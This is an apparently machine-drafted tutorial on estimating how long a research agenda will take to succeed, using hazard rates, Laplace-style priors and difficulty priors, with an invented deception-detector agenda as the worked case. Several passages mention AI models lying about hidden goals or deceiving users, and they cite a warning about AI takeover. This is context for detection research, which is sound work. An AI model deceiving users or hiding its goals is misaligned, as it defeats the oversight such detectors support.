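# How to Estimate How Long a Research Agenda Will Take to Succeed

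## What an estimate of time to success must state

A research agenda is a programme of work that takes a shared approach to one unsolved problem. Examples are building a power station that runs on magnetically confined fusion and finding a way to tell whether an AI model is deceiving its users. Estimating when an agenda will succeed, if it ever does, is a kind of forecasting that uses methods from statistics, project management and the study of expert judgment.

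AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, and to detect when the systems pursue other goals. They disagree widely about how much work remains. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso says he quit his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work, and he expects current strategies to be enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky, also mentioned in the article, still fears that researchers will not have time to learn from their mistakes before AI reaches human level.

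A date matters because people must decide where to put their money and working years. Herd and cousin_it (2026) debate one such decision in *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, and it seems hard to settle without some view on how long alignment will take. AI developers face a similar problem. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a plan from Google DeepMind, separates safety measures that a developer can apply at any time from foundational research that may take many years to produce results. Because very capable general AI might arrive before the end of the decade, the plan recommends having a set of measures ready in any case.

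An agenda may be worth pursuing even if it is expected to succeed late. In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Vladimir_Nesov (2025) points out that future AI systems might finish what humans leave incomplete, so partial progress keeps some value even where humans alone would need decades. Charbel-Raphaël replied under the post that short timelines still make such work less useful, probably by a factor of 10. This disagreement only arises once someone has judged that the agenda is slow.

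### Five things to state

Ask a researcher for that judgment and the answer may well be "about ten years". For a funder to use it, the researcher would have to add:

1. a success criterion, meaning the observable result that would count as the agenda having succeeded;
2. a start date, from which the clock runs;
3. an assumed path of effort, meaning how many people will work on the problem in each coming year;
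4. a full probability distribution over dates, including a probability of never;
5. the conditions on which all of this rests.

Time to success is then the calendar time from the start date until the agenda meets its criterion, expressed as that distribution.

Changing the criterion for success can move the estimated date by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models largely drafted and humans checked. Part of that 69-year gap reflects a real difference between the criteria, since full automation also requires firms to deploy the machines. But the review also finds that rewording the question can shift answers by ten to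 fifteen years even when the definition stays the same. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) argued that AI timelines lose value because they predict "abstract, poorly defined notions".

Specifying a criterion for success can take a lot of work, as deception detection shows. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else to accomplish some outcome. Testing a detector for it requires examples that can confidently be labeled deceptive or honest, and they argue that the field lacks them. A model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice may be responding by reflex, without trying to make Alice believe anything, and a model told to play a liar may only be role-playing. Prompts can also change what a model takes to be true, so that an apparent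 lie is an honest report of a new belief. In the worst case, they add, what a current model believes may be underdetermined.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) avoid part of this problem in *Telling FIBS* by pursuing a narrower goal. They use probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to detect knowing falsehoods, which are statements the model believes to be false. This definition doesn't require intent, and it excludes statements that are true but misleading. In one test, two models gave the same denial of a hidden goal, but only one was lying. A probe caught 94% of the lies while flagging 3% of the honest denials. The agenda looks well advanced by this criterion, but by Smith and colleagues' criterion it is doubtful that anyone can yet run the test that would show success. Two forecasters could therefore differ by many years just because they had different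 criteria in mind.

The criterion also needs an error rate. A probe in *AgentDecept* (2026) reached an AUROC of 0.979, so it would rank a random deceptive case above a random honest one about 98 times in 100. It caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs with the threshold set at a 2% false-alarm rate on neutral turns, and 18.9% at a 1% rate. The unit matters too, because a false-alarm rate of 1% per turn gives a 63% chance of at least one false alarm over a task of 100 turns, if the turns are independent.

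An estimate should state its start date because people may read it years later. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) estimated that solving alignment would take about 50 years, assuming that risk starts at 50% and each year of research reduces it by about one percentage point. In 2026, 46 years would remain only if the risk had fallen by the expected four points since then. The paper also predicts that progress will speed up as more researchers join, so the estimate depends on how many researchers there are.

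An estimate should state how much effort it assumes over time, and a plan for fusion research is a good model. In July 1976 the US Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) published *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement*, which set out five funding paths and gave rough dates for a demonstration reactor on four of them. The lowest path kept research going at an arbitrary rate, and on it a practical system "might never be built". Moderate growth pointed to the early twenty-first century, an aggressive programme to the late 1990s, an accelerated one to the early or mid-1990s, and "maximum effective effort" to around 1990. The planners drew up five paths because Congress and the budget office would decide the funding. They also noted that the programme could reach the same dates more cheaply by accepting more risk at each step. The plan's 1998 date for a reactor was the reference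 case for the aggressive path, not an unconditional promise.

An estimate must also state its conditions, meaning anything else that would change the answer. If Anyone Builds It's *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) guesses that humanity would probably succeed with a hundred years and unlimited retries, but would very likely converge on the wrong answer even with three hundred years if it could not test its theories on a superintelligent system. No calculation backs these figures, but if they are roughly right, being free to make mistakes helps more than two extra centuries. For any agenda in AI, another condition is how much of the research AI systems will do themselves. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano says that AI is starting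 to automate AI research and will speed it up within a year or two. If that carries over to safety work, one person may get far more done in a year in 2030 than now. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking for conditional forecasts because a decision-maker cannot learn from a single probability whether any action would change it.

### Hazard rates, medians and never

The hazard rate is the chance of success in the next period, given no success so far. If the hazard in year $i$ is $h_i$, the chance of success within $n$ years is

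$$P(T \le n) = 1 - (1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_n).$$

If the hazard is a constant 5% a year, for example, the chance of success within ten years is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or 40%. The median, the date by which success is as likely as not, falls in the fourteenth year, while the mean wait is 20 years. The distribution is skewed because success cannot come earlier than now but can come very late, so a few very long waits pull the mean above the median.

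Adding a 25% chance that the agenda can never succeed, while keeping the 5% hazard if it can, lowers the chance of success within ten years to 30%, moves the median to the twenty-second year, and makes the mean infinite. If the chance that it can never succeed were above one half, there would be no median date either. Ten years without success would raise that chance from 25% to 36%, because a decade of failure is more likely if success is impossible. For alignment as a whole, some people would start with a much higher chance of impossibility; *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) takes that position in its title.

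An estimate of "about ten years" could mean several things. If it is a median, the chance of success within ten years is 50%. If it is the mean wait under a constant hazard, the hazard is 10% a year and the chance is 65%. If it is the median assuming the agenda eventually works, and the speaker has an unstated belief that there is a 40% chance it never will, the chance is 30%. Giving the chance of success by a fixed date avoids this ambiguity, because that chance is defined for every distribution.

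The speaker might also mean effort. A researcher-year is one full-time researcher working for one year, so ten years for a team of 300 is 3,000 researcher-years. If the team grows by 20% a year, it does that much work in about six years. Whether the result comes in six years depends on how much of the work is serial, meaning that its steps must be done one after another and adding people does not shorten it.

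### Forecasts, targets and deadlines

A forecast gives the probability that the agenda will succeed by various dates. A target is a date someone has chosen to work towards. A deadline is a date after which success loses much of its value, and it usually comes from outside the agenda.

The ERDA plan includes both forecasts and targets. Its statement that a reactor "might operate" in the early twenty-first century at moderate funding is a vague forecast, while its statement that the aggressive programme "would be aimed at" the late 1990s is a target. Three years later the GAO, the auditor that reports to the US Congress, described fusion's prospects as a commercial energy source as unknown and warned Congress not to look to fusion to solve the nation's near-term or mid-term energy problems (GAO, 1979). Even an outside forecast that pessimistic can be consistent with the plan's target.

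Deadlines can't be treated as forecasts, though they often confuse thinking about AI. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that Christiano told an audience in Toronto he sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. If he is right, a deception detector that first works in 2036 will come too late for that danger. This is a reason to want a detector by 2029, but it isn't evidence that one will exist by then. The deadline can properly change a forecast by changing the effort expected over time, if it persuades funders to hire more people.

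### Agenda A

Comparing methods is easier when they all work on the same case. Agenda A is an invented alignment agenda, with invented figures:

- It seeks a tool that detects deliberate deception by AI models, in Smith and colleagues' strategic sense.
- It succeeds when an outside group, testing the tool on models that its builders have not seen, confirms that it catches at least 99% of deceptive transcripts and raises a false alarm on at most 0.1% of honest ones.
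- It has run for ten years, from the start of 2017 to the end of 2026, without meeting that criterion.
- Its researchers have spent 1,400 researcher-years on it.
- 300 people work on it full time now, and the number grows by 20% a year.
- The baseline conditions are that this growth continues, that researchers keep their access to models' internals, and that a researcher-year buys about what it buys today.

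The clock starts at the end of 2026, and the common question is the chance of success by the end of 2036.

Even checking the criterion is demanding. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, the testers need about 3,000 honest transcripts with no false alarms. To confirm the detection rate, they need about 300 deceptive transcripts with no misses. If any errors occur, they need a larger sample. They also have to answer the objections that Smith and colleagues raise about labeling transcripts as honest or deceptive.

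Agenda A is also bigger than its real counterparts. Shallow Review's *Lie and deception detectors* estimates that 10 to 50 full-time staff work on these detectors, and Shallow Review's *AI deception evals* estimates 30 to 80 for research that demonstrates deceptive behaviour in models. These counts are rough, because *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) is based on only about two hours of work per entry. But even the two upper figures together are less than half of Agenda A's 300, so its dates do not apply to the real field.

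### The methods

Methods for estimating time to success differ mostly in what a forecaster must already know. Some require only dates, while others require a list of milestones, which are intermediate results that the agenda must reach before it can succeed. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) uses such a list to estimate the probability of transformative AGI by 2043, rather than a time to success. It gives each necessary step a probability between 16% and 95%, conditional on the steps before it, and multiplies these to get 0.4%. Several methods also rely on a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the present one to supply a base rate. A forecaster can combine estimates from more than one method.

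| Method | What it takes in | What it gives out | Usable when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed-time prior | Time spent so far without success; a first-trial probability, the chance one would have given the first year of work | A hazard rate that falls as barren years pile up | At any time, even with no technical knowledge |
| Difficulty prior | A lower and an upper bound on the effort needed; a log-uniform prior gives every doubling between them the same probability | A distribution over researcher-years | Someone can defend the bounds |
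| Effort conversion | Researcher-years needed, headcount, growth, share of serial work | A distribution over calendar dates | An estimate of total effort exists |
| Milestone plan | Steps, with durations and chances of success; PERT (Program Evaluation and Review Technique) uses low, likely and high durations for each task | A schedule with a spread | Researchers can name the steps |
| Overrun correction | A schedule; a reference class of finished projects | A later schedule that allows for the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect a project to finish sooner than similar projects have | A plan exists, and so do records of similar ones |
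| Technology readiness levels (TRLs) | The agenda's place on a nine-step scale from basic principle observed to system proven in use; past times between steps | Time to each later step | There is a technology to place on the scale |
| Attrition rates | The share of past projects that failed or closed at each stage | A probability of never | Comparable projects have known outcomes |
| Structured expert elicitation | Separate judgments from several experts on one precise question | A distribution from each expert and a pooled one | Informed people are willing to answer |
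| Trend extrapolation | Repeated measurements of a score tied to the success criterion | The date at which the trend crosses the threshold | Comparable measurements cover several years |

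## Starting from how long the problem has gone unsolved

An elapsed-time prior estimates the remaining wait from the time already spent. The forecaster counts the years, $n$, that people have worked on a problem without success, then uses a formula to calculate the chance of success within the next $k$ years from $n$. A funder who can't judge the research can use this estimate as it is, and a specialist can adjust it based on what they know about the problem.

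The three usual formulas belong to one family and differ only in the value of one number, which people who use the simpler formulas never have to state.

### The Lindy rule

The simplest formula takes its name from the Lindy effect, the popular observation that things which have lasted a long time tend to last about as long again. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott gave the idea a derivation. Suppose a problem will stay open for $T$ years in all, and that today is a random moment in that span. Then the fraction of the span already gone, $n/T$, is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. Success comes within $k$ years if $T$ is at most $n+k$, which means that the fraction gone is at least $n/(n+k)$. The chance of that is

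$$P = 1 - \frac{n}{n+k} = \frac{k}{n+k}.$$

When $k$ equals $n$ the chance is one half. Agenda A, at ten years old, therefore gets 50% by the end of 2036.

An agenda only one year old would get a 91% chance of success over the next ten years, which seems suspiciously high. The weak point is the assumption that we are asking at a random moment in the agenda's life, because funders tend to ask early, when someone proposes it and wants money.

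### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace treated the question as one about repeated trials. Call each year a trial with the same unknown probability $p$ of success, and begin by treating every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After $n$ failures, Bayes' rule brings the average value of $p$ down to $1/(n+2)$. This is the fraction one would get by adding two imaginary trials to the real ones, a "virtual" success and a "virtual" failure. The chance of failing in all of the next $k$ years is then

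$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}\times\frac{n+2}{n+3}\times\cdots\times\frac{n+k}{n+k+1} = \frac{n+1}{n+k+1},$$

because everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator. The chance of success is what remains, $k/(1+n+k)$. For Agenda A that is 10/21, or 48%.

Davidson (2021) applied this rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy. He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He counted from the 1956 Dartmouth conference, so 64 years had passed without success by the end of 2020. The rule then gives a 16/81, or about 20%, chance of AGI by the end of 2036. Davidson considers this too high because the same rule gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year after the conference and a 91% chance within ten years, and 64 years of failure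 don't fully correct for such an optimistic start.

The rule's answer also depends on the unit of time. If a trial is a decade, Agenda A has one failure behind it and one trial to come, so its chance of success in that trial is 1/3. With one-year trials, its chance over the same decade is 48%, and with one-month trials it is 120/241, or 49.8%. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) traces the discrepancy to the starting assumption. Before any failures, the rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first decade if trials are decades, and 91% if they are years.

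Their repair drops separate trials and assumes that successes arrive at some unknown rate $\lambda$ per unit of time. They give $\lambda$ a prior proportional to $1/\lambda$, a form that stays the same whichever unit one picks. If $S$ successes have occurred in $T$ years, the chance of none in the next $t$ years is

$$\left(1+\frac{t}{T}\right)^{-S}.$$

For an unsolved problem, $S$ is zero, so the formula gives it no chance of ever being solved. Sevilla and Erdil therefore add one virtual success, which makes the chance of success $t/(T+t)$, as in the Lindy rule. Laplace's rule also approaches this result as the trials get shorter.

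This fixes the problem of units, but the estimates are still too optimistic. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their version does badly when there is good reason to expect a long wait and the record so far is short. Most research agendas, including Agenda A, fit that description.

### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson's remedy is to let the forecaster say how hard the problem looked before anyone started. His framework has four inputs:

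- The regime start-time is the date from which failures count. Failures before that date should tell us very little about the chance of success after it.
- The trial definition fixes what one attempt is. It can be a calendar year, or a given percentage increase in the researcher-years or computing power spent so far.
- The number of virtual successes controls how fast failures lower the estimate. A higher number expresses more confidence in the starting estimate.
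- The first-trial probability is the chance of success on the first trial. Laplace's rule sets it at one half.

If the first-trial probability is $1/N$ and there are $v$ virtual successes, the chance of success on the next trial after $n$ failures is $1/(N+n/v)$. *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an explainer from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI trends, gives an example. If the probability starts at 1/100 and 100 trials fail, it drops to 1/200 with one virtual success but only to 1/110 with ten. Davidson prefers a value of $v$ between 0.5 and 1, and mostly uses 1.

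With one virtual success the yearly chances multiply out just as Laplace's did, and the chance of success within $k$ more trials is

$$P = \frac{k}{u+n+k}, \qquad u = \frac{1}{\text{first-trial probability}} - 1.$$

Setting $u=1$ gives Laplace's rule and $u=0$ gives the Lindy rule. The number $u$ is the median wait one would have estimated at the outset. With one trial per year, a first-trial probability of 1/50 implies an even chance of success within 49 years. When the prior is stated as a median wait, the choice of unit doesn't affect the answer, because switching from years to months multiplies $u$, $n$ and $k$ by twelve. The distribution of waits has a long tail (in continuous time it is a Pareto distribution) and an infinite mean.

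Davidson's central estimate of the first-trial probability for AGI is 1/300. Counting from 1956, with 64 years of failure up to 2020, the chance of success in the 16 years to 2036 is $16/(299+64+16)$, or 4.2%, about a fifth of what Laplace's rule gives. A first-trial probability of 1/100 raises the chance to 8.9%, and 1/1000 lowers it to 1.5%.

These figures count each calendar year as one trial. Davidson then counted percentage increases in total researcher-years instead, and later percentage increases in the computing power ("compute") used for the largest AI systems. He expected the number of AI researchers to grow by 11% a year until 2036, and compute had recently been growing faster than its long-run trend, so many trials would occur in a short time.

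| What counts as a trial | Low first-trial probability | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Increase in researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Increase in compute | 2% | 15% | 22% |

Part of the rise in the compute row also comes from giving half the weight in its central and high figures to a much later start-time, when the computation needed to run a human brain first became affordable. Davidson initially set aside 10% to 20% for the possibility that AGI is impossible and, after weighting the different versions, arrived at 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%.

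Counting effort would give Agenda A a similar boost, because at its assumed growth rate, the total effort ever spent on it will rise more than sixfold by the end of 2036.

The framework's main weakness, which Davidson lists himself, is that it leaves out all evidence about how close the goal is. If nobody has built AGI by the end of 2026, rerunning his calendar-year calculation then gives a probability of 10/379, or 2.6%, for AGI by 2036. The estimate was 4.2% six years earlier. It falls even though AI systems improved enormously over that period, because the only new data are six more years without success and less time left before 2036. For Agenda A, the omitted evidence would include how well current probes catch lies.

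### Agenda A under each rule

| Rule | Median wait at the outset | Chance of success in the first ten years | Chance in the next ten, after ten years of failure | Median remaining wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindy | 0 years | 100% | 50% | 10 years |
| Laplace | 1 year | 91% | 48% | 11 years |
| First-trial probability 1/50 | 49 years | 17% | 14% | 59 years |
| First-trial probability 1/300 | 299 years | 3% | 3% | 309 years |

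Ten years of failure nearly halve Laplace's figure. They lower the estimate by about two and a half percentage points if the first-trial probability is 1/50, and by about a tenth of a point if it is 1/300. So for a young agenda, the estimate depends almost entirely on the first-trial probability. Agenda A would have to go unsolved for 191 years before the estimates in the last two rows were within a factor of two of each other.

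The start time matters much less here than under Laplace's rule. If someone argued that work on Agenda A began in 2007, doubling the years of failure, the estimate would fall from 14% to 13%. Under Laplace's rule, it would fall from 48% to 32%.

### Choosing the first-trial probability

Davidson suggests listing several reference classes, estimating the first-trial probability each implies, and weighting them by how relevant they seem. For AGI, he thinks the most informative class is ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. His 11 examples of success took a median of 75 years. After allowing for the failures this list leaves out, he gets a conservative first-trial probability of 1/300, which implies a 25% chance of success within a century, and an optimistic one of 1/50. He derives upper limits from other classes, such as 1/130 from the rarity of technologies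 that transform work and society. He calls all of these arguments fairly weak.

The two values used for Agenda A are therefore Davidson's conservative and optimistic estimates for this class. A deception detector is a narrower goal than AGI, which favours a value nearer 1/50, though Agenda A's success criterion is strict.

The best data come from mathematics, because the dates when a conjecture was posed and proved are usually known. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes a list of conjectures that the research group AI Impacts took from Wikipedia in 2014 and updated in 2020. The share still open falls exponentially, with a half-life of 117 years. An open conjecture therefore has a 0.59% chance of being resolved each year, or about 1/170, which is the first-trial probability Davidson takes from this class.

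Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, also started from Wikipedia. They dated 144 conjectures, 60 of them settled by January 2012, and found that a constant rate of 1% a year, which implies a half-life of 69 years, fitted about as well as anything else. If the hazard is constant, these two rates give Agenda A a 6% to 10% chance of success over ten years.

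Neither list is a fair sample. People may remember an old conjecture because it was finally proved or because it is still unproved. Hisano and Sornette think that many conjectures that were solved within a few years or decades are missing, which would make the typical conjecture easier than the data suggest. They also found that the rate of new conjectures grew by about 2% a year, roughly in line with world population, and concluded that such growth hides the true distribution of waiting times.

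If the exponential curve is right, it counts against the Lindy rule. A constant hazard means that a 200-year-old conjecture is as likely to be resolved next year as a 20-year-old one, whereas the Lindy rule makes the older one a tenth as likely. Perhaps age is a sign of difficulty and growth in the number of mathematicians has offset it, but the data can't settle whether this is so.

Hisano and Sornette went on to estimate a 41% chance that someone would solve the P versus NP problem, the best-known open question in computer science, by 2024. Nobody did, though a single miss is weak evidence against a 41% forecast. The estimate looks wrong for another reason. They say they allowed for growth in the number of mathematicians, but 41% is the chance that a constant rate of 1% a year gives over the whole 53 years since Stephen Cook posed the problem in 1971. The problem was still unsolved in 2012,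 and the same rate applied from then gives only 11% by 2024. Anyone who uses a survival curve from a reference class should calculate the chance of success from the agenda's present age onward, given that it hasn't succeeded yet.

*An in-progress experiment to test how Laplace's rule of succession performs* (Sempere, 2023) tests the rule on 206 open conjectures, using the year each was posed. Sempere used the rule to calculate 90% intervals of 6 to 16 solutions within three years and 23 to 40 within ten. A commenter objected that the conjectures share a common rate of progress in mathematics, so the experiment is closer to one observation than to 206 independent ones. The first check was due in January 2026, just before that objection became much more serious.

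### When the hazard jumps

All these formulas assume that $p$ stays the same from trial to trial. The estimated chance falls as failures accumulate only because the forecaster is learning that $p$ was low all along. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the objection that technology improves, so later trials should have better odds. In mathematics, the odds now seem to be improving by more than this objection suggests.

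In August 2026 the mathematician Thomas Bloom picked 68 open conjectures from the hundreds of unsolved problems associated with Paul Erdős. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) explains that many of the Erdős problems AI had solved earlier were obscure and could be solved with small changes to known techniques, so Bloom chose the ones that seemed hardest and most interesting. An AI system has to submit a proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

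Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports the first results, from September. Five models each had one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none. Larger budgets and repeated attempts brought Astra's count to five, at a total cost of more than $220,000.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October. That includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, and many of them came at once when OpenAI released over 700 proofs in October.

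At a rate of 0.59% a year, we would expect about a tenth of a solution among 68 conjectures in three months. The actual count is about 170 times higher. The comparison is rough, since Erdős problems differ from the Wikipedia conjectures and a new benchmark attracts effort. The Lindy rule's prediction is also too low, at about a third of a solution if the problems were fifty years old on average.

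Other collections give less precise evidence for the same conclusion. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that people and AI systems have solved ten of the 49 research problems in another Epoch set, and that AI alone solved five of those ten. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that many mathematicians call the change a phase transition.

Jin, Ke and Sui (2026), in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, searched mathematics papers posted between March and August 2026 for disclosed use of AI. The share reporting a substantive mathematical contribution from AI rose from 1.4% in March to 14.1% in August. Those papers mention 717 named open problems, and a language model labeled 510 of them "fully resolved" based on the authors' own descriptions. The oldest problem on the list is the Ramanujan–Nagell theorem, which Trygve Nagell had already proved in 1948. The count also doesn't give a success rate, because nobody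 knows how many problems people tried and failed to solve with AI.

For Epoch's repeated attempts, the number of tries is known. Astra solved problem 74 in six attempts out of six and problem 126 in four out of four, while 172 attempts on problems other than the five it solved all failed. The value of $p$ evidently varies a great deal between problems, so a few failures by one model are strong evidence about that model's chances on the same problem, although decades of human failure on problem 74 were almost no evidence about Astra's chances.

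Davidson's regime start-time can handle such a break. If AI systems take over most of the work on an agenda, the forecaster can reset the start-time to that point and discard the earlier failures. The forecaster then has to choose a new first-trial probability, with almost no record to base it on.

Applying the jump in mathematics directly to Agenda A would be a mistake, because Lean checks proofs automatically, whereas Agenda A's testers first have to decide which transcripts are deceptive. The percentages in the agenda's table also leave out any speed-up from AI, because the baseline conditions exclude it.

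### Does research have a first trial?

Some readers will object to treating each year of research as a trial, because later work depends on tools and findings from earlier years. Nobody could have built a reliable deception detector in the first year of Agenda A, for example. On this view, "the chance of success on the first trial" doesn't describe anything real.

Davidson answers in his Appendix 12 that the framework works even if the trials aren't real. Any choice of inputs implies a probability distribution over the total time or effort success will take. A forecaster can treat that distribution as the actual belief and the trials as a convenient way of writing it down. He argues that his results depend on the inputs and would change little under a different family of distributions. A forecaster who dislikes the phrase can instead state the median wait at the outset, which fixes $u$ directly.

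Davidson also compared his framework with models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. In those models, the yearly chance of success starts much lower, rises to a peak and then slowly declines. After a few decades the two approaches agreed to within a factor of two, because someone who doesn't know how many steps remain has to allow for the possibility that only one is left. Davidson grants that the argument isn't conclusive and that he tried only a few models of this kind.

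His defence is good for AGI, which had gone unsolved for 64 years, but weaker for Agenda A, which is ten years old and still in the period when the models' estimates differ most. If its researchers know of several steps they still have to take, 14% is probably too high, even for someone who thinks 1/50 was the right starting point.

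## Starting from how hard the problem might be

A difficulty prior assigns probabilities to the total number of researcher-years a problem might take to solve. The forecaster then rules out any total that researchers have already put in without solving it. By contrast, an elapsed-time prior based on calendar years counts a year the same whether three people worked on the problem or three hundred.

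Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, set out a simple model of this kind in 2014. It is meant for one-off problems, such as proving the Goldbach conjecture or building an economical fusion reactor, where nobody knows the resources needed even to within an order of magnitude. Giving every child a laptop is also hard, but the resources needed are fairly easy to estimate because the same task is repeated many times.

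### The threshold model

In the model, a problem has a difficulty $D$, which is the amount of effort needed to solve it completely. Any less effort achieves nothing. This is a simplification, because real researchers vary in skill and luck, but Cotton-Barratt doubts that accounting for this variation would change the answers much.

All the uncertainty is then about $D$. Cotton-Barratt counts a forecaster as ignorant of its order of magnitude if there is no number $X$ for which they put more than about 30% probability on $D$ lying between $X$ and $10X$. Such a forecaster's probability distribution is broad and probably smooth on a logarithmic scale. Cotton-Barratt approximates it with a distribution that is flat on that scale between a lower bound $x$ and an upper bound $y$, which makes the prior log-uniform. In the example he plots, the approximation is never off by much more than a factor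 of two over the central range.

The chance of success before total effort reaches $z$ is the share of the box that lies below $z$:

$$P(D \le z) = \frac{\ln(z/x)}{\ln(y/x)}.$$

With bounds of 100 and one million researcher-years, for example, going from 100 to 1,000 has a 25% chance of solving the problem, and so does going from 100,000 to one million. Each doubling has the same chance of solving the problem but takes twice as many additional researcher-years as the one before.

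If researchers have spent $z$ without success, $D$ must be greater than $z$. The forecaster cuts off the part of the box below $z$ and rescales the rest so that it adds up to one. The chance that a larger total, $z'$, will be enough is then

$$\frac{\ln(z'/x)-\ln(z/x)}{\ln(y/x)-\ln(z/x)} = \frac{\ln(z'/z)}{\ln(y/z)}.$$

The lower bound has dropped out, so for an agenda that is already under way the forecaster only has to defend the upper one.

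Agenda A has used 1,400 researcher-years. Suppose it could need up to one million. Then $\ln(y/z)$ is 6.57, and each doubling of total effort adds 0.693/6.57, or about 10.5 percentage points, to the chance of success. The next researcher-year has about a 1 in 9,200 chance of succeeding. On the assumed growth path, the agenda will gain about 8,500 researcher-years by the end of 2036, which brings the total to 9,900 and gives a 30% chance of success by then. With an upper bound of 100,000 the chance is 46%, and with ten million it is 22%.

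A tenfold error in the upper bound therefore moves the answer by 8 to 16 percentage points, a small effect compared with that of the first-trial probability in the previous section. But choosing a low upper bound assumes more knowledge than it seems to. Between 1,400 and 100,000 researcher-years, each tenfold range holds 54% of the probability, so anyone who sets the upper bound at 100,000 is claiming to know roughly how hard the rest of the problem is.

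All these figures assume the problem has a solution. If there is a 25% chance it has none, the 30% falls to 22% and the 46% to 34%. The 25% should be the forecaster's current estimate, which already takes the ten years of failure into account.

### A prior with no upper bound

Someone who can't defend any upper bound can use a Pareto distribution, in which large difficulties become steadily less likely but never impossible. Cotton-Barratt reaches it by supposing that the forecaster knows nothing about the scale of the problem. The prior then has to look the same in any unit, which makes it a power law, and updating on the effort already spent turns it into a Pareto distribution. After $z$ units without success, the next unit succeeds with a chance of about $\alpha/z$, where the shape parameter $\alpha$ sets how thin the tail is. The chance of success by the time the total reaches $z'$ is

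$$1-\left(\frac{z}{z'}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

He credits the idea to Fallenstein and Mennen's *Predicting AGI* (2013). They justified the distribution by dimensional analysis, by its connection with a family called stable distributions, and by Laplace's rule applied to an unknown constant hazard rate. *New Paper*, the announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains that they were predicting when researchers would have a clear idea of how much further progress AGI requires, not when AGI itself would arrive.

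When $\alpha$ is 1, the formula is the Lindy rule with researcher-years in place of years. It gives Agenda A an 86% chance of success by 2036 instead of 50%, because total effort will be seven times as large by then, while the agenda's age will only have doubled. Few people would believe 86% for such a strict criterion, which suggests a lower $\alpha$.

Cotton-Barratt hoped to estimate $\alpha$ from a broad class of solved problems, and the mathematical conjectures allow a rough estimate. If total effort grows at a steady rate $g$, a Pareto prior implies a constant hazard rate of $\alpha g$ a year. The two lists of conjectures in the previous section had nearly constant hazard rates of 0.59% and 1% a year. This puts $\alpha$ between 0.3 and 0.5 if mathematical effort grew by 2% a year, as the number of new conjectures did, and at half that if it grew by 4%.

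| Prior over total effort | Chance from the next doubling | Chance by the end of 2036 | The same, with a 25% chance of impossibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform up to 100,000 | 16% | 46% | 34% |
| Log-uniform up to 1 million | 10.5% | 30% | 22% |
| Log-uniform up to 10 million | 8% | 22% | 17% |
| Pareto, $\alpha$ = 0.15 | 10% | 25% | 19% |
| Pareto, $\alpha$ = 0.5 | 29% | 62% | 47% |
| Pareto, $\alpha$ = 1 | 50% | 86% | 64% |

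Under a Pareto prior, the next doubling has the same chance of success however many have failed, whereas under a log-uniform prior that chance rises with each failure because less room is left below the upper bound. Near the bound, the log-uniform prior therefore gives a high probability of success, even though so many failures would lead a sensible person to doubt the bound.

### When the forecaster knows more

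Cotton-Barratt names several kinds of knowledge that make the flat box a poor fit. One is knowing that a problem requires a minimum amount of routine work. If a problem consists of an unknown part plus 1,000 units of predictable labour, its difficulty can't be below 1,000, and much of the probability may lie just above that. Suppose Agenda A's researchers must spend 2,000 researcher-years building and labelling test cases after they find a working method. The agenda's chance of success by 2036 then falls from 30% to 26%, and it has no chance of succeeding during the first 2,000 researcher-years.

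Another is a known slow route. If brute force would certainly work once effort reached 100,000, the only uncertainty is whether a quicker method exists. The distribution is then spread out below 100,000, with a spike at 100,000 for the chance that nothing quicker exists. A forecaster who put that chance at 40% would give Agenda A 60% of its earlier 46%, or 27%.

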